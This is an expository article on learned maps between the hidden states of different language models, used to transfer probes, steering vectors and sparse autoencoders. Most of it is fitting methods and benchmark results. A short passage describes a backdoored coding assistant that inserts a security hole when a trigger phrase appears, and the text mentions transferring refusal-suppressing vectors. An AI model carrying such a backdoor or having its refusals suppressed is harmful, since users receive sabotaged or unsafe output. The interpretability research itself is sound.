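# Learned maps between the hidden states of independently trained language models

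## Why a direction from one model cannot be used in another as it stands

A learned map between hidden states is a function, usually one matrix multiplication plus a constant, that takes one language model's internal state on a text and estimates another model's state on the same text. Researchers fit such maps because many of their tools for language models are directions, which are lines through the space of internal states along which, for example, true statements separate from false ones. A direction found in one model is of no use in another as it stands, because each training run starts from random weights and ends up with its own coordinates. The list of numbers that marks "true" in one model marks something else, or nothing in particular, in another.

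### Hidden states and the tools built on them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In current models this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of transformers, describes the layers as reading from and writing to a "residual stream". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) accordingly defines the hidden state of a token after a given layer, also called its activation, as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Layers also move information from earlier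 tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of a text holds a good deal of information about the whole text.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the hidden state. Usually it is a single direction $w$, and the score of a state $h$ is the dot product $w^\top h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. To build a truthfulness probe, Sadeghi and Becker collect the states at the end of true and false answers to quiz questions and look for a direction that gives the true ones higher scores.

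A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute it as a mean difference, the average state when a concept is present minus the average state when it is absent. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) subtract the average state on English tokens from the average state on tokens of another European language, and use the result to make a model answer in that language.

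Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder can be used without anyone naming the concept first. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has far more entries than the state has numbers. The state for "Tuesday" might be written as a large amount of one direction that is active on days of the week, plus a little of another that is active at the start of a sentence.

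A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt contains one odd phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. A steering vector can suppress a backdoor, and researchers have tried to transfer such vectors between models.

### Two models with the same facts in different coordinates

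Suppose two tiny models have hidden states of only two numbers each. Both models encode whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative and whether the text is in French or English.

| Text | State in model A | State in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, French | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Positive, English | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Negative, French | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negative, English | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

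In model A, the first number represents sentiment and the second represents language. Model B has the same square of four points rotated by a quarter turn, so its second number represents sentiment and its first represents language with the sign flipped. Neither arrangement is better, and each model's later layers have weights that fit its own arrangement.

Adding (1, 0) to a hidden state in A makes the text more positive. Adding the same vector in B leaves the sentiment unchanged and shifts the text from French towards English. A sentiment probe copied from A also fails in B. In A, the probe labels a text positive when the first number in its hidden state is positive. In B, the same rule labels every English text positive and every French text negative, so it is right half the time, the same as guessing.

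The repair takes two shared texts. Run the positive French text and the negative French text through both models, and look for a matrix that sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) to (−1, −1). Only one does:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fitted rotation sends A's sentiment direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is where B keeps sentiment. A rotation like this one transfers both probes and steering vectors, but other maps need more care. The fit requires no labels for B, because it uses only the fact that the two states in each pair come from the same text. These shared texts are called anchor inputs. Model A, for which the tool was built, is the source model, and B is the target model. The choice of anchors matters even in this small example. If they had been the positive French text and the negative English one, whose states are exact opposites, the second pair would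 have added no information, and infinitely many matrices would have fitted both pairs, most of which would map sentiment incorrectly.

A direction copied from one model to another would still be mostly right if the two models' hidden states differed by only a small rotation. A random rotation can be that small in two dimensions but almost never in 512, where it typically leaves a direction with an overlap of about 4% with the original.

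The hidden states of real transformers can be rotated in this way. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing models, proves that applying any rotation or reflection to a transformer's weights leaves its output unchanged, provided that the network normalises each state using only its overall size. *ARO* (2026) specifies that the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, from the token vectors to the output. For every such model, there are therefore infinitely many others with identical behaviour but different hidden states.

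Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each coordinate. This probably limits how information can be arranged across coordinates, but doesn't fix the arrangement. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so nothing in it would make two training runs use the same coordinate for the same information.

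In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether the hidden states of separately trained models differ by a rotation, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with 512 numbers per state, each trained from a different random seed. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy to the states of the others. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average state. After McCann fitted a single rotation on one batch of shared text, the same autoencoder recovered 85–99% of the variation in the states. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and no closer to a reshuffling of coordinates than chance would make them. Steering vectors copied without a rotation disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's, though this measures how far the predictions moved, not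 whether they moved towards the concept. These models are very small by current standards, and they share an architecture and a training set, so they are about as favourable a case for a pure rotation as one could find in practice.

### Width, depth, scale and tokenizer

Most pairs of models that people care about differ by more than a rotation. Their hidden states often differ in width, and a list of 512 numbers can't be added to a list of several thousand. Depth also varies, so someone has to decide which layers to pair. Sadeghi and Becker match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B with layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. The hidden states of these two models also have very different scales. Within one class of texts, the average variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which means typical spreads of 0.1 and 60 to 80. A vector of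 the right length for LLaMA would therefore have no noticeable effect in Gemma, while one of the right length for Gemma would ruin LLaMA's output.

The two models may also have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. If one model cuts "unbelievable" into three tokens and the other cuts it into two, the second model has no third state to pair with the third state in the first. A common solution is to pair only the states at the last token of each text, where both models have processed the same words.

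"Independently trained" therefore covers different situations. The most similar models are two checkpoints from a single training run, but even their hidden states can differ. McCann found that an autoencoder copied between an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia-70m run failed outright, and that a rotation repaired most of the damage. Next are runs that differ only in their seed, and then models of different sizes within one family, trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues study pairs like these, such as Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. Models from different families differ most, because developer, architecture, tokenizer and data all change together. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. When a map fails between two families, it is hard to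 tell which of these differences caused the failure. The families' training data still overlaps, because developers draw on much of the same public web.

### Why researchers want maps

The practical motive for a map is to avoid rebuilding tools for every new model, since, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, each tool belongs to one model. How much work a map would save depends on the tool. Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of compute, so reusing one from a smaller model is attractive. A direction for refusal (a model's declining of harmful requests) takes little work to build from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues compute theirs from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and anyone who can run those through the target model can compute a direction for it in minutes. Tools that depend on human labels fall somewhere in between.

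For refusal, then, the interest is mostly scientific. If a direction from one model has the same effect in another after a simple map, that is evidence that the two models represent the concept in corresponding ways, and perhaps that some findings about one model's internals apply to models in general. The map must be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could learn the concept by itself, and its success would then not show that the models' representations correspond.

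### From vision networks to direct translation

Learned maps between separately trained representations predate large language models. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) traces one origin to 2013, when researchers used a small bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map between the word vectors of two languages. The other origin is in computer vision, where *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, a procedure now called stitching. The combined network got more than 99% of images wrong when the two parts were connected directly. With a learned linear layer between them, the error fell to between 43% and 50%, depending on where the networks were cut, compared with 43% for the intact network.

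Lenc and Vedaldi also came close to isolating the effect of training data, which comparisons between language model families rarely do. The figures above are for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeated the experiment with early layers from a network of similar design trained on pictures of places. This change made no difference at the first layer. At the fifth, the error was 65%, compared with 50% when the early layers came from a network trained on ImageNet and 52% when they came from one trained on both collections. Early layers seem to be generic, while later ones depend more on what the network was trained to do.

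In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test whether successful networks have similar internals or each has its own incompatible ones. Their results favoured similarity. Joining networks that differed only in their random starting point raised error by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them raised it by up to 5. To check whether the joining layer was doing the learning, they also used an untrained network as the donor. The increase in error was then large, especially for cuts deep in the network.

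Stitching of this kind still trains the joining layer on the task. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by replacing the original coordinates with relative ones, which describe each input by how similar its state is, in angle, to the states of a fixed set of anchor inputs. Rotations do not change angles, so in the toy example the positive French and positive English texts are at right angles in both models. For two sets of English word vectors trained on different text, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones, with 300 anchors. However, any component that uses the relative coordinates has to be trained on them, which rules out most existing tools.

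Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, removed that drawback by using the anchors to fit a map straight from one model's space to the other's. They then applied the second model's existing classifier to the translated states. Their main classifiers were linear, so they were in effect transferring probes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a classifier scored 0.95 on its own model's states, 0.16 on another model's untranslated states, and 0.93 after a fitted rotation. Translation worked less well on text. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopaedia entries by topic, the corresponding scores were 0.78, 0.07 and 0.66. The text models were mostly of the BERT type, which turn a passage into vectors but do not write replies that could be steered.

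## How the maps are fitted

To fit a map, a researcher chooses anchor inputs, runs both models on them and saves the hidden states. The researcher then decides which tokens and layers to pair, fits a function from one model's states to the other's, and tests it on text not used in the fit. For the simplest maps, fitting takes a single formula that a laptop can evaluate in seconds, so mistakes are more likely in the other steps.

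### Anchor inputs and token pairs

Anchor inputs are usually unrelated to the tool that the map will transfer. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) fitted maps using 1,030 prompts from LIMA, a small collection of varied questions and writing requests, and later used those maps to transfer changes in how a model refuses harmful requests. The states from neutral anchors like these can be saved once and reused for every tool. But if the anchors hardly vary in the concept that matters for a tool, they provide little information about how to map it.

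When two models share a tokenizer, every token of every anchor text gives a pair of states, one from each model. Chen and colleagues, who map only between models of the same family, ran 180,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens (128 for Gemma) through both models, giving up to 92 million pairs.

Across families the tokens no longer line up. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair them by character position. Let $e^A_i$ be the position in the text at which token $i$ of model A ends, and $e^B_k$ the same for token $k$ of model B. Token $i$ is paired with

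$$j = \arg\min_k \{\, e^B_k : e^B_k \ge e^A_i \,\},$$

the first token of B that ends at the same character or later. Suppose A cuts "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", which end at characters 2, 8 and 12, while B cuts it into "unbeliev" and "able", which end at 8 and 12. The rule pairs A's second token with B's first and A's third with B's second, and in both cases the two models have read exactly the same letters. It also pairs A's "un" with B's "unbeliev", and there B has read six letters more.

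Gorbett and Jana map B's states to A's, so the input state always covers at least as much text as the state it has to match. The drawback is that A's state at "un" largely encodes a prediction of the text that follows, while B's state at "unbeliev" already contains information about that text, which it won't when the combined system generates new text. Dropping pairs of states whose tokens end at different points in the text would remove this leak but leave less data for fitting the map.

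Most other groups avoid the problem by pairing only last tokens. This gives one pair per text, so Wang and colleagues have 1,030 pairs, compared with millions for Chen and colleagues. Sadeghi and Becker run 6,400 Wikipedia sentences twice, once cut off halfway and once in full, which doubles the number of pairs and adds states from the middle of a sentence. Without such cuts, a last-token map is fitted only on the ends of texts. With prompts in chat format, the last token is typically a formatting marker that opens the model's reply, and a map fitted there may not work in the middle of a paragraph.

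### Which layers to pair

The commonest rule is equal relative depth. For layer $\ell_t$ of a target model with $L_t$ layers, it picks the source layer

$$\ell_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\,\ell_t \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Layer 20 of a 36-layer target is thus paired with layer 8 of a 16-layer source. Wang and colleagues use this rule, as do Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who transfer reasoning behaviour between models of different sizes. The rule costs nothing and rests on the observation that layers at similar fractions of the depth tend to do similar work. A variant called terminal alignment counts back from the output instead, so that last layer meets last layer.

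To choose which layers to map between, Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and compare it with every layer of the larger one using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). SVCCA first reduces each layer's states to the directions in which they vary most. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values rise and fall together over the same tokens, and averages their correlations. They pick the layer with the highest average. Because the score measures how well linear combinations of the two sets of states agree, it predicts how well a linear map will fit, and it takes little compute to calculate.

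The search and the relative-depth rule don't always give the same layer. The search matched layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70m to layer 4 of 12 in Pythia-160m, where equal relative depth would give layer 6. It matched layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small to layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, where relative depth gives layer 12. For Gemma 2, the search gave layer 33 of 42 and relative depth gave layer 32.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare layers at intervals of one eighth of the model's depth. They keep the layer where directions for the same behaviour, such as refusal or sentiment, agree best across model families. As described, this rule needs behaviour directions from every model, including the supposedly new one. This fits poorly with their aim of transferring to a model without any labelled examples from it, even though the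 map itself uses none.

Gorbett and Jana use the states just before the output layer. When they tried other layers, linear maps failed almost entirely until the last one or two. This seems to conflict with other groups' results from mapping middle layers, but Chen and colleagues map between models in the same family, while Gorbett and Jana mostly map across families. The groups also judge success differently.

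### Affine and orthogonal maps

Write $x_i$ for the source state of pair $i$ and $y_i$ for the target state. An affine map predicts $y_i$ as $Mx_i + b$. Ridge regression chooses $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert Mx_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large entries count against the fit. Subtract the average state from each model's states and put the results side by side as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The solution is then

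$$M = YX^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - M\bar{x}.$$

The first factor, $YX^\top$, records how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate over the anchors. The inverse corrects for how the source coordinates vary with one another.

The earlier example with two numbers per state shows the effect of $\lambda$. If we fit a matrix without an offset on the positive French and negative French texts, the formula gives the correct rotation multiplied by $2/(2+\lambda)$. The map is exact when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 2$ it rotates every vector correctly but halves its length.

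A sensible value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the source states. A penalty that dominates a fit from LLaMA-3.1-8B would be negligible in a fit from Gemma-3-12B, whose states are much larger. Gorbett and Jana fix $\lambda$ at 0.0001 for all their models. Sadeghi and Becker choose it separately for each pair of models by testing values on 3,200 held-out texts, which is safer.

Wang and colleagues leave out both the penalty and the offset. They compute their matrices with the pseudoinverse, a standard generalisation of the matrix inverse, once for each direction between the two models. This took an average of 6.35 seconds on a laptop for all the layer pairs they needed (14 to 18). A map from states of 4,096 numbers to states of 3,072 has 12.6 million entries, and each row of the matrix has 4,096 unknowns with only 1,030 anchors to determine them. Infinitely many matrices therefore fit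 the anchors perfectly, so a perfect fit on the anchors is no evidence that the map is good. The pseudoinverse gives the matrix with the smallest entries overall.

The orthogonal Procrustes map is much more constrained. It allows only rotations and reflections, so it minimises $\lVert QX - Y \rVert_F^2$ subject to $Q^\top Q = I$. The solution again starts from $YX^\top$. Any matrix can be factored into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along separate axes and a second rotation or reflection. This factoring is the singular value decomposition, $YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. Procrustes throws the stretch away:

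$$Q = UV^\top.$$

Fitting a rotation between two models' hidden states takes one matrix decomposition. If the models differ in width, a researcher can pad the shorter states with zeros. If they differ in overall scale, a single multiplier for the whole map corrects the difference. The map still can't match the states when one model stretches some directions relative to others, because a rotation preserves relative lengths and the multiplier scales every direction by the same amount.

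In return, fitting the map with this constraint takes fewer anchors. In the two-number example, infinitely many matrices fitted the positive French and negative English texts, but only the correct rotation and one reflection also preserve lengths and angles.

### Two maps that undo each other

Some uses need a map in each direction, and maps fitted by two separate regressions do not undo each other. Suppose each model had one number per state, and the two numbers correlated at 0.9 over the anchors. If both are measured in standard deviations from the mean, the best prediction of each is 0.9 times the other, so mapping a number to the other model and back multiplies it by 0.81.

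Chen and colleagues deal with this by training both maps at once. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the states of the smaller and the larger model on the same token, with $T_\uparrow(h) = P_\uparrow h + b_\uparrow$ mapping up from A to B and $T_\downarrow(h) = P_\downarrow h + b_\downarrow$ mapping down. The loss for one token is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\
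&+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B\big),
\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms ask each map to match the other model's state. The last two penalise whatever a round trip fails to return. A round trip that starts in the larger model can never be perfect, since its states have to pass through a space with fewer dimensions.

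The round-trip terms multiply the two unknown matrices together, so this loss has no closed-form solution. Chen and colleagues minimise it by gradient descent with the Adam algorithm, in two passes over the data. They tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. The penalty made the mapped states work better in the receiving model. For their Pythia pair, they estimate that training both maps takes $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations once the states are saved, a little over 1% of the $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ needed for a sparse autoencoder on the larger model.

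### Maps through fewer dimensions

When anchors are scarce, another option is to align only the directions in which the states vary most. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this to support their Master Key Hypothesis, the idea that a capability such as step-by-step reasoning is a direction in a low-dimensional space that different models share up to a linear map.

They run both models on $n$ unlabelled questions, with $n$ far below the width of either model, and keep the last-token states. A singular value decomposition of each model's states yields its $k$ strongest directions, which form the columns of $V_s$ for the source and $V_t$ for the target. Each state then shrinks to $k$ numbers, $V_s^\top x_i$ or $V_t^\top y_i$. Ordinary least squares finds the $k \times k$ matrix $W$ that best turns the one into the other, and the full map is

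$$R = V_t\, W\, V_s^\top.$$

With $k = 50$, for example, the regression fits 2,500 coefficients instead of millions. The map deletes everything in the source state that lies outside the $k$ chosen directions. This removes noise, but also any concept that varies too little for its direction to be chosen. Because Balasubramanian and colleagues don't subtract the average state first, one of the $k$ directions will often represent that average.

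They describe the method as free of training and labels, which is true of the map. However, they choose $k$, $n$ and the steering strength by searching for the best performance on a development set, which requires correct answers for mathematics problems.

An autoencoder map also passes through a middle space but bends the state on the way. In its simplest form it is

$$\hat{y} = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + c_1) + c_2,$$

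where the encoder $W_1$ takes the source state into the middle space, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number there, and the decoder $W_2$ builds a state for the target model. Without $\sigma$ this would be an affine map of low rank. With it, the map can follow curved relations between the two sets of states, but it needs gradient training, more data, and choices about width and training length that a closed-form fit avoids. It also has no single matrix to apply to a direction. Adding the same vector to two different source states can shift the mapped states in two different ways.

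### Coordinates relative to anchors

The relative coordinates of Moschella and colleagues describe a state by its similarity to the states of the anchors. Kim and Han add a way to convert these coordinates into a hidden state of a new model. Their method requires no fitting, unlike the methods described so far, which fit a function from one space to another.

Their anchors are 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 standard test sets. For each model $m$, they subtract the average anchor state $\mu_m$ from every anchor state, scale the results to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix $\hat{A}_m$. A hidden state $h$ then has the shared coordinates

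$$\hat{A}_m \frac{h - \mu_m}{\lVert h - \mu_m \rVert},$$

which are 300 cosine similarities, one per anchor. A direction $v$ is already a difference between states, so they don't subtract the average from it, and its coordinates are $\hat{A}_m v / \lVert v \rVert$. Vectors from models of any width become lists of 300 numbers that can be compared and averaged. Kim and Han average the coordinates of the same behaviour direction over several source models to get one shared direction $c$, and bring it into a new model $t$ by

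$$v_t = \hat{A}_t^\top c.$$

In words, they add up the new model's anchor states, each weighted by the matching coordinate of $c$.

This last step uses the transpose of $\hat{A}_t$ in place of an inverse, and Kim and Han point out that it doesn't exactly reverse the first step. With one source model $s$, the method maps a direction $v$ to $\hat{A}_t^\top \hat{A}_s v$, up to its length. Apart from the scaling of the anchor states, $\hat{A}_t^\top \hat{A}_s$ is the factor $YX^\top$ from the regression formula without the inverse that follows it. Ridge regression approaches the same factor as $\lambda$ becomes very large. The method therefore exaggerates the directions in which anchor states vary a lot and nearly loses those in which they vary little, though it needs only 300 prompts and no fitting.

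Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, tackle two related weaknesses. Randomly chosen anchors can be redundant, and cosine similarity discards length and changes when a model shifts its states or stretches them unevenly. In place of single texts, they use weighted averages of many texts as anchors, and learn one set of weights for all models. In place of the cosine, they use

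$$s(x, a) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's states, which records how its coordinates vary together. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts back the correction that plain similarities leave out. If one model's states were an invertible affine transformation of another's, the two models would give identical coordinates.

With both changes and 300 anchors, a sentiment classifier trained on an English text encoder had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 91 to 92 on a French one, up from 69 with random anchors and cosines. The new coordinates also matched sentences between GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma better than the old ones did, though all the sentences came from templates, so they were less varied than ordinary text.

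### Checking the fit

The usual check is $R^2$ on held-out text, the share of the variation in the target's states that the mapped states account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect map has an $R^2$ of 1, and a map that always returns the average state has an $R^2$ of 0. Sadeghi and Becker report $R^2$ separately for neutral text and for texts that express the concept they want to transfer, since a map may do well on Wikipedia sentences and badly on quiz answers. Even on texts that express the concept, a map that loses it completely can still score 0.99 if the concept accounts for only 1% of the variation.

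Retrieval tests measure whether the map keeps texts distinct. Recall at 1 is the share of held-out texts whose mapped source state is closer to their own real target state than to that of any other held-out text. A map that sends every text close to the average target state can have a tolerable squared error, but it will have low recall.

### Learning which layers correspond

Pairing each layer with exactly one other is convenient, but one model may do in three layers what another does in five. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called MATCHA that builds each target layer's state from a learned blend of source layers.

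MATCHA borrows the attention mechanism that transformers use to decide which earlier tokens to draw on, and applies it to layers. Each target layer $\ell$ has a learned list of numbers $q_\ell$, its query. Each source layer $j$ produces a key from its own state on the current prompt, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The better a query and a key match, the more weight that source layer gets:

$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{\exp(q_\ell^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_\ell^\top k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

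where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights for each target layer are positive and add up to 1. The queries can't depend on the target's states, because those are what the map has to predict. The keys do depend on the source's states, so the blend can change from one prompt to the next.

The rest of the map works on the blended state:

$$\tilde{x}_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j} x_j, \qquad z_\ell = W \tilde{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{FF}(z_\ell).$$

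A single matrix $W$, shared across all layers, maps the blend into the target's space, and FF, a small two-layer network, adds a nonlinear correction. Gradient descent trains all the parts together to reduce the squared error over every target layer. Before training, Sudakov and colleagues rescale the layers to a common scale so that those with large values don't dominate the error.

Older layer rules are nearly special cases of this one. If one source layer's score exceeds all the others by a margin $m$, the weights differ in total by at most $2(L_s - 1)e^{-m}$ from putting all the weight on that layer. With $L_s = 32$ source layers and $m = 10$, that is less than 0.003. The proof that MATCHA can produce such margins assumes that the layer a state came from can be determined from a linear function of the state.

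Sudakov and colleagues trained maps between seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 2B. That gives 42 ordered pairs. They fitted every map on last-token states from LIMA prompts and tested retrieval on LIMA's 300 test prompts, where guessing would give a recall at 1 of about 0.003.

| Method | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper to shallower (18 pairs) | Shallower to deeper (18 pairs) |
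|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Terminal alignment | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Fixed blend by layer similarity | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

Sudakov and colleagues sorted the pairs in the last two columns, "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", by number of layers. A map from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B therefore counts as bigger to smaller, because Qwen has 36 layers and Llama has 32, even though Llama has more parameters.

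The relative-depth row keeps MATCHA's shared matrix and correction network and replaces only the learned blend with a single layer chosen by the formula. The gap between its scores and MATCHA's, 0.09 to 0.12, is therefore the best estimate of how much the blend adds to the score. Command-V uses the same layer formula but fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, so its lower scores come from the fitting method. About 1,000 prompts provide about 1,000 examples for each separate regression, but about 1,000 per layer for the shared matrix. The separate regressions can still do very well within a model family. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, Command-V scored 0.904 against 0.783 for relative depth. It also had the best recall of any method on 7 of the 42 model pairs.

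The comparison is biased towards MATCHA because Sudakov and colleagues searched 72 combinations of training settings for it on each pair of models, and only 6 for relative depth.

The learned weights mostly lie near the line of equal relative depth, spread over a band of neighbouring layers, and the band bends around the middle when the models differ in depth. The pattern is least clear for Gemma, whose pairs also had lower scores. Kim and Han also found Gemma to be the outlier. In their shared coordinates, behaviour directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with one another and 0.19 with Gemma's. The band suggests, but does not prove, that one layer's work is spread over several layers in the other model. Each layer only adds to the state it receives, so neighbouring states are much alike, and averaging a few of them may simply reduce noise.

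To test whether the blend matters, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the few most heavily weighted source layers for each target layer. Every cut lowered retrieval, and keeping only one layer lowered it most. By their description, they made these cuts in maps already trained on blends, which exaggerates the loss. The relative-depth maps were trained on single layers from the start, so they are a fairer test of what one layer can do.

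The evidence that the blend should change with the prompt is weaker. A version with freely learned but fixed weights averaged 0.71, slightly below relative depth, and Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layer correspondences may depend on the input. But for many pairs, a fixed blend is enough once training has found a good one. They also replaced the changing weights in fully trained MATCHA maps with their average over a set of prompts. This frozen version had the best recall on 10 of the 42 pairs, against 25 for MATCHA itself. On precision at 1, which is measured by searching in the other direction, from the real target state to the mapped ones, it was best on 21 pairs, against 19 for MATCHA. It failed badly on some pairs, scoring 0.28 from Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma, where MATCHA scored 0.78.

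An unstructured neural network did much worse. Sudakov and colleagues concatenated the states from all the source layers and trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to output all the target's states at once. Its recall averaged about 0.56 and was lowest, at 0.33, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-3B. For that pair, the MLP has about 2 billion weights and was trained on roughly 1,000 prompts. Its squared error was also higher than MATCHA's on nearly all pairs, but a lower error did not guarantee better retrieval. From Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma, the MLP had a lower validation error than MATCHA (0.091 against 0.093) but also a lower recall (0.67 against 0.81).

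Good retrieval does not show that a mapped state works inside the target. To tell 300 unrelated prompts apart, a map mainly has to preserve their topics, but the target's later layers may rely on details that hardly change the distance between two texts. Another of the study's measures is slightly closer to a test of function because it compares real and mapped states after they have passed through the target's output layer. On that measure, MATCHA scored between 0.42 and 0.46, and its lead over the next best method shrank to between 0.005 and 0.014. This measure still skips the target's remaining layers. Sudakov and colleagues went on to test their maps by transferring a probe and a refusal-suppressing vector between models.

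## How probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders pass through a map

A fitted map converts hidden states, but a steering vector is a change to a state and a probe scores states, so each needs its own rule for passing through the map.

The forward map, $h_B \approx M h_A + b$, predicts the hidden states of target model B from those of source model A. The reverse map, $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, is fitted with the two models exchanged. Steering vectors are transferred from A to B with $M$, and probes with $N$.

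### The rule for steering vectors

Steering in A moves a state from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. To find the matching move in B, map both states and subtract:

$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$. Sadeghi and Becker and Chen and colleagues both use this rule.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, map a steering vector $\delta$ to $M\delta + b$, keeping the offset $b$. That would be right for a point, such as the average state on French text, but for a difference between two averages it adds the same vector $b$ for every concept. Suppose $M$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and $b = (0, 3)$. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) push in opposite directions in A. With the offset, they become (2, 3) and (−2, 3), which have the same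 larger component.

Bello and colleagues' explanation for why such maps exist also gives a reason to drop the offset. They model each hidden state as a weighted sum of shared features plus a constant, and the offset only reconciles the two models' constants. The constant cancels in a mean difference, so there is nothing for the offset to reconcile. Their transferred refusal vector worked about as well as a native one even with the offset included, so the offset was presumably small compared with $M\delta$ in that case.

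### The rule for probes

A probe in A gives a state the score $w^\top h_A$. When only B is running there is no $h_A$ to score, but the reverse map estimates it:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c.$$

The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. Sadeghi and Becker measure only this ordering, but a probe that raises an alarm above a fixed score must include the constant.

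Without the offset, the earlier map $M$ is diag(2, 0.5), and its reverse $N$ is diag(0.5, 2). The probe (1, 1) in A adds the two coordinates, so it gives the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same score.

| | One text | Another text |
|---|---|---|
| State in A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Score in A with the probe (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| State in B | (6, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| Score in B with $N^\top w$ = (0.5, 2) | 4 | 4 |
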